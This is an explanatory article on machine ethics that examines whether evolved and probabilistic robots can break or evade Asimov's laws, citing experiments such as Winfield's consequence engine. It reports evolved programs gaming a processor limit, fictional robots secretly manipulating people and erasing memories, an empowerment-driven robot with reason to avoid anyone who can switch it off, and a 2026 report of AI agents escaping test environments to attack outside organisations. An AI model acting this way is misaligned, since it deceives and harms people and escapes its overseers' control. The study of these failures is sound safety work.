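# Can evolved and probabilistic robots break ethical rules such as Asimov's laws?

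## What are Asimov's laws, and what are evolved and probabilistic robots?

Asimov's laws of robotics are rules that the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov devised in the early 1940s for the robots in a series of short stories. They put human safety first, obedience to humans second and the robot's own survival third. Writers on machine ethics (the study of how to make machines behave in morally acceptable ways) still use the laws to test whether a short list of rules could keep people safe.

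Evolved and probabilistic robots make that test harder. An evolved robot gets its controller, the program or neural network that turns sensor readings into actions, from evolutionary search, in which a computer copies, varies and selects candidate controllers over many generations. No person writes the result line by line, so it is unclear where a rule would sit. A probabilistic robot chooses its actions by weighing how likely the possible outcomes are and how good or bad each would be, so the rule has to apply to harms that may or may not happen.

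### The laws and their history

Asimov's First Law forbids a robot to injure a "human being" or, "through inaction", to let one come to harm. The Second Law requires it to "obey the orders given it by human beings", except where an order would conflict with the First. The Third requires it to protect its own existence, unless doing so would conflict with either of the other two. Philosophers call this kind of ranking lexical priority, meaning that no gain on a lower rule can make up for any loss on a higher one. A robot therefore may not let one person come to harm in order to carry out a thousand orders.

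Asimov traced the laws to a conversation in December 1940 with John W. Campbell, the editor of the magazine *Astounding Science-Fiction*. According to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Asimov, Isaac*, each man essentially gave the other the credit. The First Law appeared by itself in the story "Liar!" (May 1941), and all three appeared together in "Runaround" (March 1942). Asimov later placed the Zeroth Law above them. It extends the First Law's bans on doing harm and on letting it happen from individual humans to humanity as a whole, and it allows a robot to injure one person for the good of all. According to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Laws of Robotics*, the Zeroth Law is implied in "The Evitable Conflict" (June 1950) and stated outright in the novel *Robots and Empire* (1985).

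Asimov's laws helped end the pulp-magazine convention of the robot as a metal monster, and they gave him his plots. *Asimov's Laws of Robotics* (Clarke, 1994) describes them as primarily a literary device, ambiguous and inconsistent enough to supply the conflicts for a great many stories. In the stories, the laws are part of the robot's "positronic" brain. Asimov first treated them as carefully engineered safeguards, and later as so deep a part of the brain's mathematics that his fictional scientists could not design a working brain without them. Real robots have no such foundation, so someone has to decide where in the machine a rule goes and what form it takes.

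### Objectives, penalties and constraints

Suppose a household robot carries tea from the kitchen to the living room. Its designers have to write a specification, which is an exact statement, in words or code, of what the robot must and must not do. The specification includes an objective, which is what the robot scores points for. For example, the robot might earn 10 points for a quick delivery along the hallway and 4 for a slow one through the dining room.

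Now suppose a child sits down in the hallway, and the robot would hit her if it took the quick route. The designers could protect her with a penalty, a number of points that the robot loses if it hits a person. If they set the penalty at 5, the robot still earns 10 − 5 = 5 points by taking the hallway, which is more than the 4 it earns by going around, so it hits the child. If they set it at 100, the robot would earn −90 in the hallway, so it goes around. The larger penalty works in this case, but because it is finite, a large enough gain would outweigh it.

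An ethical constraint, by contrast, forbids some actions or outcomes however well they serve the task. The robot first rules out every route that would hit a person, no matter how many points a quick delivery is worth, and then compares the scores of the remaining routes. If no route remains, the robot stays where it is and does not deliver the tea.

The First Law reads as an unusually demanding constraint. A list of forbidden movements would cover its ban on injury but not its clause on inaction, which requires the robot to put down the tea and act if the child is about to fall down the stairs. A constraint is also only as good as its specification. If the robot's software recognises people by their upright posture, the rule does not cover a crawling child.

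### How evolutionary search works

Evolution can take place in a computer as well as in nature, because it needs only replication, variation and selection, as Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018), in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, explain. Floreano and Keller (2010), in *Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection*, describe an experiment that shows the whole procedure. A small two-wheeled robot, with six distance sensors on one side and two on the other, had to find its way round a looping maze. The search went as follows:

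1. The computer generates a population of 80 genotypes. A genotype is a string of bits that encodes a robot, much as DNA encodes an organism, and at the start the bits are random.
2. Each genotype becomes a controller. Here the bits set the strength of the connections in a small neural network that links the eight sensors to the two wheels.
3. Each controller drives the robot in the maze, and a fitness function gives it a score for how efficiently it moves.
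4. The computer selects the genotypes with the highest scores as parents of the next generation.
5. It pairs the parents, mixes their bits (recombination) and changes some bits at random (mutation).
6. The new generation goes back to step 2, and the cycle repeats until behaviour settles.

The researchers ran this search on three separate populations. Within 100 generations, most robots drove without collisions. The researchers had not specified which end of the round robot was the front, but the best robots all drove with the six-sensor side forward, because those that drove the other way hit corners more often and so were less likely to become parents. The best robots also settled at about half their top speed. When the researchers forced them to go faster, they hit walls because the sensors refreshed only every 300 milliseconds.

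This result is encouraging for robot safety, because the search found a prudent speed that no engineer had asked for. But the finished controller avoids walls only through a pattern of connection strengths, not through an explicit instruction such as "do not hit walls". The pattern arose because collisions lowered a robot's chance of reproducing.

Details vary between experiments. In *Cognitive Offloading Does Not Prevent but Rather Promotes Cognitive Development*, the search began with 20 random genotypes. Each produced one copy, in which every bit initially had a 2% chance of mutating, and the copy survived only if it outscored the worst of the parents. The score was an average over 16 trials, and over 32 late in the search. The number of trials matters for safety because selection cannot act on an accident that never happens during them, and an accident that happens once in a thousand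 trials has only about a 3% chance of happening in 32.

*Robot Evolution* (Eiben, Ellers and colleagues, 2021) uses the term "second order engineering" for this way of working, in which people build the system that builds the robot. The designer of the tea robot can write a rule directly into its code, but a designer who relies on evolution has to put the rule in the fitness function, in a test that each new robot must pass, or in a part of the machine that evolution cannot alter.

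### How a probabilistic robot decides

Suppose the tea robot's hallway is now dark and its camera detects a shape on the rug. A probabilistic controller responds in four steps.

The controller starts with a belief, a set of probabilities for the ways the world might be. From the camera image and stored information about the house, it computes a 95% probability that the shape is a cushion it can roll over and a 5% probability that it is a child. Next, it works out the possible outcomes of each action. Driving down the hallway leads to a quick delivery if the shape is a cushion, or a quick delivery and an injured child if it is a child. The dining-room route leads to a slow delivery in either case. The controller then assigns values to these three outcomes, which are 10, −90 and 4 with the larger penalty from before. Finally, it chooses an action, usually the one with the highest expected value,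 which is the sum of the values of the action's possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability.

Hallway: (0.95 × 10) + (0.05 × −90) = 9.5 − 4.5 = 5

Dining room: 1 × 4 = 4

So the robot takes the hallway, with a one-in-twenty chance of hitting a child. The penalty of 100 was enough to make it go round when the child was certainly there, but multiplied by 0.05 it shrinks to 5, the same as the weak penalty that failed earlier. At a probability of 6% the two routes tie, and above that the robot goes round.

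The robot has not malfunctioned in making this calculation. It is harder to say whether it has broken the First Law, because the law forbids harm but doesn't mention the chance of harm. Designers who prefer a constraint to a penalty face the same problem, and have to set a risk threshold, a probability of harm below which the robot may act.

Working out what could follow from an action is a substantial task. In Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot*, the roboticist Alan Winfield describes a robot that does this with a "consequence engine", an internal simulation that estimates the results of its possible actions. He finds it much harder to see how to build a robot that follows duties or virtues, so designers have a practical reason to favour machines that judge by consequences.

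A robot can be both evolved and probabilistic, because "evolved" describes where its controller came from and "probabilistic" describes how the controller picks an action. For example, evolutionary search might set the values that the controller multiplies by its probabilities. Real robots often mix methods in similar ways. *Enhancing robot evolution through Lamarckian principles* (Luo, Miras and colleagues, 2023) combined evolution with learning. The bodies and controllers of simulated robots evolved, and each new robot also improved its controller by practice before the computer scored it. Success in reaching a series of target points served as both the fitness function and the reward for learning, so any harm missing from that measure would not have lowered a robot's fitness or its reward.

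Most learned controllers in current robots come from methods other than evolution, chiefly reinforcement learning and imitation of human demonstrations. In reinforcement learning, a robot tries out actions and a reward strengthens the successful ones. This also pushes the controller towards a score, so much of what applies to fitness functions applies to reinforcement learning.

### Built-in safety and ethical reasoning

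The maze robot avoids collisions without any representation of a rule, whereas Asimov's robots consult their laws before they act. The philosopher James Moor gave this difference its usual names. An implicit ethical agent, writes Moor, in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, has ethical considerations built into its design, typically for safety or security. His examples are aircraft devices that warn pilots of approaching ground and cash machines that check the available funds before they pay out. An explicit ethical agent can identify and process ethical information about a variety of situations and work out what to do, including when principles conflict. Moor places Asimov's robots in this group. (His scheme has two further categories: machines whose actions merely happen to have ethical effects, and full ethical agents such as adult humans, with consciousness and free will.)

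Asimov came to think that his laws described good tools in general. For example, a hammer has a handle for a better grip, and a safety switch cuts the power when current may be leaking through the user. In Moor's terms, these tools are implicit ethical agents.

The tea robot is harder to classify. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the use of formal methods to estimate utility as an example of explicit ethical agency, and by that standard a robot that computes expected values would qualify. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024) has a stricter definition, under which questions of right and wrong must themselves enter into the decision process. The tea robot's arithmetic includes the number −90, but nothing marks it as a wrong done to a child rather than, say, the price of a carpet, so under this definition the robot is an implicit agent. The stricter definition is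 more useful here because it separates a robot that has a rule from one whose numbers happen to produce acceptable behaviour. However, Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, allows that the difference may sometimes be only a matter of degree.

Evolution does not rule out explicit agents. Moor suggests that a machine might acquire ethical insight through a genetic algorithm, a form of evolutionary search. The maze robots are far from having such insight, and progress toward explicit agents has been slow even with other methods. In *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (2019), Winfield counted only a handful of proofs of concept, all "only minimally ethical".

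### Four senses of "undermine"

A robot can undermine an ethical rule in four ways:

- It breaks a rule when it acts against it, as the tea robot does when it runs into the child.
- It evades a rule when it keeps the letter and defeats the purpose. Lehman and colleagues report that evolved programs under a limit on processor use simply slept forever, which kept them within the limit and got no work done.
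- It loses a rule when the rule drops out as the system changes. Floreano and Keller describe predator robots that became so good at catching prey that they lost the ability to avoid walls, since the chase almost always ended before they reached one.
- It discredits a rule when it shows that the rule cannot guide action. In Asimov's *Foundation and Earth* (1986) the robot Daneel admits that, in practice, robots could never decide what injures humanity as a whole.

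The same behaviour can break a rule or evade it, depending on what the rule forbids. For example, evolved robots that hide information from one another may break a rule against deception but evade one that forbids only false signals.

Only discrediting counts against the rule itself. A robot that runs into a child gives no reason to think that running into children is acceptable, just as a speeding driver does not show that the speed limit is wrong. When a robot breaks, evades or loses a rule, the fault may lie in its controller, its fitness function or its designers' specification, and the rule may still be a good one. Even Daneel's admission shows only that the Zeroth Law is a poor instruction for a robot, and leaves open whether harming humanity is wrong.

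## Do Asimov's laws fail even when a robot obeys them?

Asimov's laws can fail even when a robot obeys them, because they leave important words undefined and give no guidance for many conflicts. A robot with a faultless controller that carries out the laws exactly may still hurt someone, obey the wrong person or fail to act at all. An evolved or probabilistic robot would have these problems in addition to any of its own.

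### Defining harm and human beings

The First Law protects a "human being" from "harm" but defines neither term. In "Liar!", a mind-reading robot knows that unwelcome truths would hurt people's feelings, so it tells them what they want to hear. It obeys the First Law on a reasonable reading of "harm", but people can't trust what it says. Designers could stop the lying by limiting "harm" to bodily injury, but then the law would no longer prevent a robot from stealing someone's savings.

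A flat ban on injury would also forbid some acts that most people would call rescues. In Asimov's first robot story, the robot Robbie snatches a girl out of the path of a tractor so fast that it knocks the breath out of her. Clarke points out that robots in the stories often cannot act without some risk to a human, so a useful robot has to judge how far it may depart from the laws.

The definition of "human being" matters even more, because whoever writes it decides whom the robot protects. A designer could define humans by skin colour, height or accent, and the robot could then injure everyone else without breaking the First Law. In one of the later novels, robots see this danger and define humans as all members of the species *Homo sapiens*. In another story, a robot reasons that it should obey whoever is fittest in mind, character and knowledge, regardless of bodily form, and concludes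 that the fittest "human being" it knows is a fellow robot.

A robot also cannot avoid a harm that it doesn't know about, a gap that a murderer exploits in Asimov's novel *The Naked Sun*.

### The duty to prevent harm

The words "through inaction" create a duty to prevent any harm, however distant or minor, and however much effort or sacrifice that takes. Suppose the tea robot learns that a neighbour is about to go climbing without a rope. The First Law requires it to put down the tea and stop him, even though he has chosen the risk freely. There is nearly always somebody the robot could keep from some harm, and the First Law outranks every order, so a robot that took the clause literally might never deliver the tea.

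Asimov did set one limit on this duty, which is that a robot need not destroy itself trying to prevent a harm it knows it cannot prevent. But this does little to narrow the duty of a strong and well-informed robot, which can prevent a great deal of harm.

Removing the clause creates a different problem, as Asimov showed in an early story that Clarke discusses. In the story, robots keep "rescuing" people whose work involves short and fairly harmless exposure to gamma radiation. To stop the interruptions, officials obtain robots whose First Law only bans injuring people. Such a robot could let go of a heavy weight above someone, knowing it could catch the weight in time. Letting go injures nobody, but once the weight is falling, the robot has no duty to catch it.

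### Conflicting orders and equal victims

The Second Law requires a robot to obey human beings but does not specify which ones. If one parent tells the tea robot to go to the living room and the other tells it to stay in the kitchen, the law supports both orders and gives the robot no way to choose between them. It does not give adults priority over children or owners priority over strangers, so a passer-by could cancel an owner's instructions. Clarke sees something admirable in this, since the laws treat people as equals, whereas most technology serves whoever owns it.

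People could also create situations in which a robot breaks the First Law whatever it does. Someone might threaten to kill himself unless the robot injures a third person. If the robot refuses, it allows a death through inaction, and if it agrees, it breaks the ban on injury.

A similar conflict can arise when nobody intends harm. Suppose a shelf is falling on two people and the robot has time to pull only one clear. Whichever person it saves, it allows the other to come to harm. Without the inaction clause, the robot could obey the law by standing still, but then both people would be hurt.

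Asimov's later novels call the resulting paralysis "roblock", short for robot block. His more advanced robots escape it by choosing unpredictably between equal harms and sticking to the choice. When one group is larger, some of them save that group. Both policies may be sensible, but neither appears in the First Law, and saving the larger group leads to new disputes. For example, a surgeon could save several patients by letting one dying patient die sooner and using his organs. Asimov's practical answer was to keep robots out of the operating theatre.

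### "Runaround" as a balance of two drives

In "Runaround", two men on Mercury need selenium to restore a failing life-support system. They send a robot nicknamed Speedy to fetch some from a nearby pool, but it does not come back. They find it running in a huge circle around the pool, talking as though drunk.

Speedy circles the pool for two reasons. Donovan, one of the men, worded the order casually, so the Second Law pulls Speedy only weakly towards the pool. Speedy was also very expensive, so its makers gave it an unusually strong Third Law, and something near the pool is dangerous to robots. According to Robohub's *Asimov's laws of robotics are not the moral guidelines they appear to*, the threat recedes as Speedy retreats, and the robot is then obliged to go back for the selenium.

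To illustrate the balance with invented numbers, suppose the order pulls the robot towards the pool with a strength of 4 at every distance. The danger pushes it away with a strength of 10 at the edge of the pool, falling by 1 for every 10 metres from the edge.

| Distance from pool | Pull of the order | Push of the danger | What Speedy does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 metres | 4 | 8 | Retreats |
| 60 metres | 4 | 4 | Circles |
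| 80 metres | 4 | 2 | Approaches |

At 60 metres the drives cancel out. Nothing holds Speedy to one spot on that circle, so the robot keeps moving around it. A firm order with a strength of 12 would have sent Speedy all the way to the centre.

The men first try to drive Speedy back by putting oxalic acid, which can destroy it, in its path. This only moves the balance point. If the acid added 2 to the push at every distance, Speedy would circle at 80 metres instead of 60. They finally succeed by using the First Law. The other man, Powell, walks out into the deadly heat, and the need to save him overrides both drives.

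Speedy doesn't quite follow the laws as Asimov worded them. In that wording, the Second Law has lexical priority over the Third, so even a casual order should outweigh any danger to the robot. Speedy's brain instead gives each law a strength that varies with the situation, so a big enough danger can outweigh a weak order, just as a big enough gain outweighs a finite penalty. The fault therefore lies mainly in how the robot's makers implemented the laws.

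Strict priority would have ended the circling, but a careless remark could then send a valuable robot to its destruction. Clarke suggests that robots should recognise a deadlock and either pick a course arbitrarily or move a short distance and reassess. Speedy would have to pick a course and keep to it, because after a short move the two drives would bring it back to the circle.

### How the Zeroth Law permits harm to individuals

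Asimov added the Zeroth Law because the original First Law would require a robot to protect one person even if doing so put humanity's survival at risk. But the exception it makes to the First Law is so wide that a robot could obey its laws and still kill an innocent person based on a guess. Suppose a robot believes that a chemist's research could one day lead to a weapon that kills everyone. The original First Law forbids the robot to injure her, but the Zeroth Law overrides it without specifying how likely the danger must be. If the robot puts the chance at one in a million and counts 8 billion people, it expects 8,000 deaths if it leaves her alone and one if it kills her. Even if it has overestimated the danger a thousandfold, leaving her alone would still lead to 8 expected deaths.

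The guess would also be hard to check. It is far harder to estimate what will happen to humanity than what will happen to one person. One of Asimov's own robots objects that the Zeroth Law deals with "vague groups and probabilities", whereas the First Law deals with "specific individuals and certainties". Clarke observes that this contrast is too sharp, because harm to individuals involves probabilities too. The tea robot in the dark hallway, for example, had only a 5% belief that the shape was a child.

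Nautilus' *Isaac Asimov Showed Us How to Avoid the AI Apocalypse* (2026) calls the law "essentially a doomsday clause" because it lets robots justify local atrocities by appealing to the greater good. In the 2004 film *I, Robot*, for example, the central machine decides that people cannot be trusted with their own future and sends robots into the streets to take control by force.

Asimov's robots can mostly control people without force. In one story, the machines that run the world economy make deliberate mistakes so that people will think they still have a role. In the later novels, a telepathic robot steers people's decisions, and Clarke notes that the laws would let it erase the memories of anyone who discovered its power, to spare them the alarm. The robots eventually conclude that they must "shape" humanity as well as choose between humans. People in these novels become comfortable and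 stagnant. Whether that is harm depends on the definition of "harm", which the robots provide by this point.

### Turning the First Law into code

A defender of the laws could reply that these problems come from loose English, which a programmer could make precise. Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics*, tried to do this for "softbots", software agents that carry out tasks on a computer. In one example, a user tells a softbot to bring disk use below 90%, and it does so by deleting irreplaceable documents.

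Their solution has two kinds of rule. A "dont-disturb" rule names a condition that the agent must never make false. If *C* is the condition, *W*₀ the state of the world at the start and *Wⱼ* the state after step *j* of the agent's plan, the rule is:

If *C* is true in *W*₀, then *C* must be true in every *Wⱼ*.

A "restore" rule is weaker. The agent may disturb the condition while it works but must restore it by the end, for example by compressing a file again after reading it. Dont-disturb rules outrank the user's orders, which outrank restore rules. The agent would therefore refuse an order that it could carry out only by destroying protected files, but it would leave a file uncompressed if the order required that.

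For the softbot, the condition is that every file must either still exist or have a copy on tape. Before the agent adds an action to its plan, it checks whether the action would violate the condition. If so, it has four possible responses:

1. It can show that the effect was already present, so the action does no new damage.
2. If the action does damage only in certain circumstances, it can make sure that those circumstances do not arise.
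3. It can add a step that keeps the condition true, such as copying the file to tape.
4. It can reject the action and look for another way to reach the goal.

Suppose the softbot considers deleting a paper. Deleting it would do new damage, because the paper still exists. The delete command always deletes, so the agent cannot prevent the damage by avoiding certain circumstances. It must either make a copy or leave the paper alone. The check is also quick. Its running time grows with the number of effects an action has multiplied by the length of the rule, so the agent does not need to compare every possible plan.

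This is progress on the ban on injury. The rules can never contradict one another, because they forbid only new damage, and an agent that does nothing causes none. But the method does not solve the problem of defining harm, since a person still has to list the conditions worth protecting. It also assumes that the agent has complete and correct information, that only the agent changes the world and that every action has a predictable effect, none of which is guaranteed for a tea robot in a house with a child.

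The inaction clause was hard to treat this way. Weld and Etzioni considered extending the rules so that an agent would also prevent damage by other people. If the agent did not know what those people were trying to do, it might undo their work before they finished. It might also refuse useful jobs and spend all its time looking for dangers to prevent. Even in a simplified world of computer files, the duty to prevent harm was as unlimited as in Asimov's stories.

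### Learned duties and human responsibility

Susan Anderson, a philosopher, and Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, object to the fixed order of the laws. In *Robot Be Good*, published in Scientific American, they cite Asimov's story "The Bicentennial Man", in which bullies order a robot to dismantle himself. The Second Law obliges him to obey, and the First Law prevents him from defending himself in any way that would hurt the bullies. Readers who think the robot matters morally will find this cruel, and those who regard him as a machine can still object that the laws let vandals destroy someone else's property.

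The Andersons propose replacing the ranked laws with what philosophers call *prima facie* duties. Each duty holds unless another overrides it in a particular case. For example, people should keep their promises, but may break a trivial one to prevent serious harm. To find out when one duty should override another, the Andersons use a machine-learning program that extracts a general principle from cases in which people agree on the right decision.

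They tested the method on Nao, a small humanoid robot that reminds patients to take their medicine. Nao weighs the good the medicine would do, the harm of missing a dose and the patient's right to decide. A supervisor, usually a doctor, enters how large the benefit and harm could be and how quickly they would develop. The program derived a principle from its training cases that the robot should challenge a patient's refusal when accepting it would fail to prevent harm or would severely neglect the patient's welfare. Nao therefore accepts some refusals and repeats its reminder as the possible harm or loss of benefit grows. It emails the supervisor only when the patient could suffer harm or lose considerable benefit.

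Asimov's laws would handle this case badly, because any harm from a missed dose would outrank the patient's wish to be left alone. But Nao chooses among only a few actions, and its principle depends on the cases people selected. The Andersons think machines should not decide on their own where ethicists disagree about what is permissible. Their method therefore leaves people to decide the hardest conflicts, such as the choice between two victims.

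The roboticist Robin Murphy and the engineer David Woods argued in 2009 that the First Law makes the robot responsible for safety, when legally it is a product. If it hurts someone, investigators will look for the people who built it, instructed it or failed to stop it. Murphy and Woods also doubted that robots of the time could follow the laws at all, because they could not reliably recognise people or understand open-ended speech. In CRASAR's *Beyond Asimov; The Three Laws of Responsible Robotics*, Murphy recalls a researcher who told the press that his robot met the First Law because it avoided people. It actually avoided sources of heat, so it would also avoid a radiator and might fail to detect a person in a thick coat.

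Murphy and Woods proposed three replacement laws:

1. People may not deploy a robot unless the robot and the humans working with it together meet the highest legal and professional standards of safety and ethics.
2. A robot must respond to people in ways that suit their roles.
3. A robot must have enough independence to protect itself, provided that it can hand over control smoothly and keeps to the other two laws.

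The law on roles directly addresses conflicting orders. For example, a robot could ignore a hacker and ask someone who exceeds their authority to get a superior's approval. The bullies in "The Bicentennial Man" would have no authority to order a robot's destruction. But the replacement for the First Law applies to people, so it does not determine which of two victims a robot should save. The robot's designers have to decide that before they deploy it, and they remain responsible for the result.

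### Can empowerment replace the laws?

Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, try to do without words such as "harm". Their robot instead tries to increase a quantity called empowerment, which measures how much someone's possible actions influence what that person will later perceive. In everyday terms, a robot that protects a person's empowerment keeps her options open.

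The measure comes from information theory, the mathematics of communication. Suppose a woman stands in an open room and can step in any of four directions, each of which takes her to a different place. Her choice makes a difference among four outcomes, so her empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If someone locks her in a cupboard where no step gets her anywhere, only one outcome remains, and her empowerment is log₂ 1 = 0 bits. Death also reduces it to zero. The general formula is:

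*E* = max *I*(*A*; *S*)

Here *A* is her actions, *S* is what her senses register afterwards, and *I* is the mutual information between them, which is how much can be learned about one from the other. The maximum is over all the ways she could choose her actions. If her steps had random results, *I* would fall, because her choices would make less difference to what happened.

Salge and Polani replace the three laws with three versions of the empowerment measure. Human empowerment replaces the First Law, since injury and confinement both reduce it. The influence of a person's actions on what the robot perceives replaces the Second Law, which gives the robot a reason to stay within the person's reach and respond predictably. The robot's own empowerment replaces the Third Law. At each step, the robot estimates the empowerment that each available action would lead to and picks the action with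 the highest estimate.

In one simulation, a laser beam blocks a person's way but cannot hurt the robot. When the person comes near, the robot's best position is in front of the beam, where its body makes a gap for the person to walk through. The robot has no reason to block the beam when the person is elsewhere, and it was given no rule about lasers. Scientific American's *Asimov's Laws Won't Stop Robots from Harming Humans*, an essay by one of the researchers, gives further examples. A robot would open a locked door for someone, and although it would generally avoid pushing people, it could push someone clear of a falling object. It would also have a reason not to imprison people for their own safety, because confinement takes away their options.

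So empowerment handles some cases that defeat the laws. It gives a robot a reason to help as well as a reason to avoid causing injury, and it counts many kinds of loss without a list. Other cases are harder:

- **Harm that leaves options open.** A person in pain, or one who has just received a cruel insult, may be able to do everything she could do before. Theft does reduce a person's options, but a robot that looks only a few steps ahead would not see the effect.
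- **Dangerous options.** If a robot opens a stair gate, a toddler has more places to go. Salge and Polani explain that an agent might like to be able to jump off a cliff, because it values the option without intending to use it. A toddler might use the option by accident. A robot that predicts her stumbling would rate the open stairs lower, so her safety depends on how well it predicts her.
- **Unpredictable people.** Someone whose actions are hard to foresee lowers the robot's control over its surroundings. A robot that protects its own empowerment therefore tends to keep away from such people, who may include a confused patient in need of help. It also has a reason to avoid anyone who can switch it off.
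- **Several people at once.** The formula concerns one person's actions and perceptions. If two people need the same robot, its designers have to add a rule for comparing them.

The order of priorities is also less secure than in Asimov's laws. In one experiment, a human player in a video game had a computer-controlled companion that used a weighted sum of the different kinds of empowerment. When enemies attacked, the companion saved itself first, because the player had more health left, and then killed the enemies. This was reasonable in the game, but when a robot adds its own interests to a person's, a large enough gain for the robot can outweigh a loss for the person. A strict order of priorities is meant to prevent this.

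Salge and Polani do not claim a complete account of ethical behaviour. They treat safety, compliance and robustness as secondary to a robot's main task, and their simulations are demonstrations of principle. Empowerment looks useful as a guide to helpful behaviour within limits that people set, but much less useful as a replacement for those limits.

### What the laws get right

Judging the laws as an engineering standard would be unfair, because Asimov needed them to go wrong for his stories. Princeton University's *An Asimov Box for Safeguarding Robots* (2026) names a proposed safeguard after him but acknowledges the laws' literary purpose.

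Critics of the laws also share some of their priorities. Weld and Etzioni wanted an agent to put avoiding harm ahead of obeying orders, and they credited the idea to Asimov. Salge and Polani set out to preserve the intuitions that make people agree with the laws. Vague wording is not a decisive objection either, since human legislation also uses words like "harm". But courts settle what such words mean in each case, and a robot in a new situation has to act without waiting for a court.

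Adding more laws does not solve the problem. Clarke drafted an extended set, including rules that a robot may not act unless the laws govern its actions and may not help build a robot exempt from them. He concluded that even this set would not always ensure proper behaviour, and that each addition removed some of the simplicity that made the laws attractive. The most defensible part of Asimov's scheme is therefore its ordering, which puts human safety above obedience and obedience above the robot's survival. Designers still have to define the terms, limit the duties and decide how to handle conflicts.

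### The public debate of September 2026

In 2026, AI companies disclosed that some of their agents had escaped test environments and attacked outside organisations. Chris Inglis, a former US national cyber director, then argued that it was time to remember Asimov's laws, according to HotNews.ro's *„Asimov a avut dreptate”. Avertisment după atacurile recente lansate de modele AI*. He compared the agents to a dog told to hunt rabbits in a yard with an open gate, and said nobody should be surprised to find it hunting three streets away.

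On 15 September, the technology investor Tyler Winklevoss went further and wrote that AI companies could "hardcode" the laws into their models today. The journalist Novak (2026) gave his own objections in *Noted Brain Genius Tyler Winklevoss Thinks Isaac Asimov Already Solved the AI*, an opinion piece on the technology site Gizmodo. A Ukrainian news report, РБК-Україна's *Закони робототехніки для ШІ* ("Laws of robotics for AI"), cited Gizmodo when it stated that scientists had already called the idea too naive, but the Gizmodo article quotes no scientists.

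The objections are still good. An AI agent that stole billions from a bank would cause no immediate physical injury, so it might satisfy a narrow reading of the First Law. On the broadest reading, the law might forbid ordinary business, which often leaves someone poorer. Novak also points to military customers. The US Defense Department blacklisted Anthropic when the AI company would not drop its limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and a model that obeyed the First Law would be even more restricted.

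Laws are also difficult to hardcode into current AI models. Developers train these models on large amounts of text and then adjust their behaviour through feedback, so there is no single line of code where a law could go. Cameron Berg, who directs an AI research institute, told Nautilus that developers cannot simply instruct a model to be "pro-social" and consider the problem solved, although he thinks training gives developers growing influence over how models behave.

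Few commentators defend the laws as a working specification. Even Tait, in *Vindicating the Three Laws of Robotics*, begins by acknowledging that they are widely regarded as flawed safety principles. Nautilus surveys alternatives, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell's idea of machines that learn what people want by observing them, and the mixture of fixed rules and learning that Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen recommended in their 2009 book *Moral Machines*. The sociologist Dariusz Jemielniak has proposed a fourth law against machines that deceive people by posing as human. Legislators have adopted similar rules. In early 2026, California began requiring companion chatbots to disclose that they are not human, and a European Union disclosure rule took effect that August. Both rules apply to the companies that make the machines, as Murphy and Woods had recommended for robots.

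## What happens when Asimov's laws are put into real machines?

Machines can follow versions of Asimov's laws in simple tests. Small robots have stopped a stand-in for a person from walking into danger, and have put its safety above obeying orders and their own survival. But one of these robots often saved nobody when two stand-ins were in danger, and changing one line of code in another made it act as an opponent instead of a helper. Since 2025, researchers have also given the laws to language models as written instructions. The models' answers about which actions are acceptable usually match people's judgments, but these tests measure what a model writes, not how a robot moves.

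### The consequence engine

Alan Winfield's consequence engine, the internal simulation that predicts the results of a robot's actions, was the basis of an early attempt to build the First Law into a physical robot. Winfield describes the work, which he did with Christian Blum and Wenguo Liu, in Robohub's *Experiments designing an ethical robot* (2014). The robot works in four steps:

1. It lists the actions it could take next, such as standing still or turning left.
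2. It simulates each action, along with the likely movements of anyone nearby.
3. It scores how safe each simulated outcome is for itself and for the person.
4. It applies an ethical rule to the scores and carries out the action that the rule selects.

Suppose the robot and a person to its right are both heading towards a hole in the ground. If the robot goes straight on, it falls in. If it turns right, it will probably bump into the person. If it stands still or turns left, it stays safe, but the person falls in.

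Under Winfield's rule, if the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot picks an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise, it picks the action that is least dangerous for the person. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a fall has a danger score of 10 and a bump has a score of 3. Three of the robot's four actions would let the person fall, and turning right would bump into her, so the robot turns right.

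Winfield's rule is one way to settle conflicts between the First Law's two bans. The robot compares injury with harm through inaction and accepts the smaller. The rule also covers the Third Law, because the robot protects itself when nothing it does would affect the person's safety. It leaves out the Second Law, since nobody gives the robot orders.

### One rescue, then two

Winfield's team tested the rule on a small pitch left over from robot football. A marked square represented the hole, and the researchers gave the rescuer robot the square's location. A second robot, which represented the person, could not detect the hole and drove straight towards it.

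The rescuer set off towards its own goal, predicted that the other robot would fall into the hole, and changed course to block its path. The other robot's collision avoidance made it swerve away from the hole, and the rescuer resumed its journey. The rescue succeeded in every run, but it relied on the other robot's programming. A real person might step around the rescuer and carry on.

The researchers then added a third robot as a second endangered person. They deliberately gave the rescuer no rule for choosing between the two, partly because Winfield thought that ethicists should write such a rule, not engineers. They arranged the starting positions so that the rescuer would detect both at about the same time. The results over 33 runs were:

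| Outcome | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Saved one | 16 | 48% |
| Saved both | 3 | 9% |
| Saved neither | 14 | 42% |

The rescuer saved both robots only when it dealt with the first quickly enough to reach the second. The 14 complete failures are harder to explain, because there was enough time to save one. Videos showed that the rescuer sometimes started towards one robot, almost immediately detected the other and changed course, losing so much time that both fell in.

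The rule allows this because it compares only the outcomes available at the moment, without giving extra weight to finishing a rescue already under way. Each change of course can look reasonable by itself, but together they lead to the worst result. In total, the rescuer saved 22 of the 66 endangered robots. If it had picked one at random each time and kept going, it could have saved at least 33.

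This failure therefore has a fairly simple remedy, which Asimov's more advanced robots also use against roblock. The team also set out to create a balanced dilemma, so the 42% figure isn't a general failure rate.

### All three laws in a humanoid robot

Winfield's next project added the Second Law. In *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) used two NAO humanoid robots in a 3 by 2.5 metre arena. The arena had two small tables as destinations, one of which the researchers labelled dangerous. One robot played the person, and the other had an "Ethical Layer", a separate program that simulates the actions its controller proposes and can overrule them.

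The Ethical Layer turns safety into a number between 0 and 1. If *d* is the predicted final distance in metres from the dangerous table, the safety score is:

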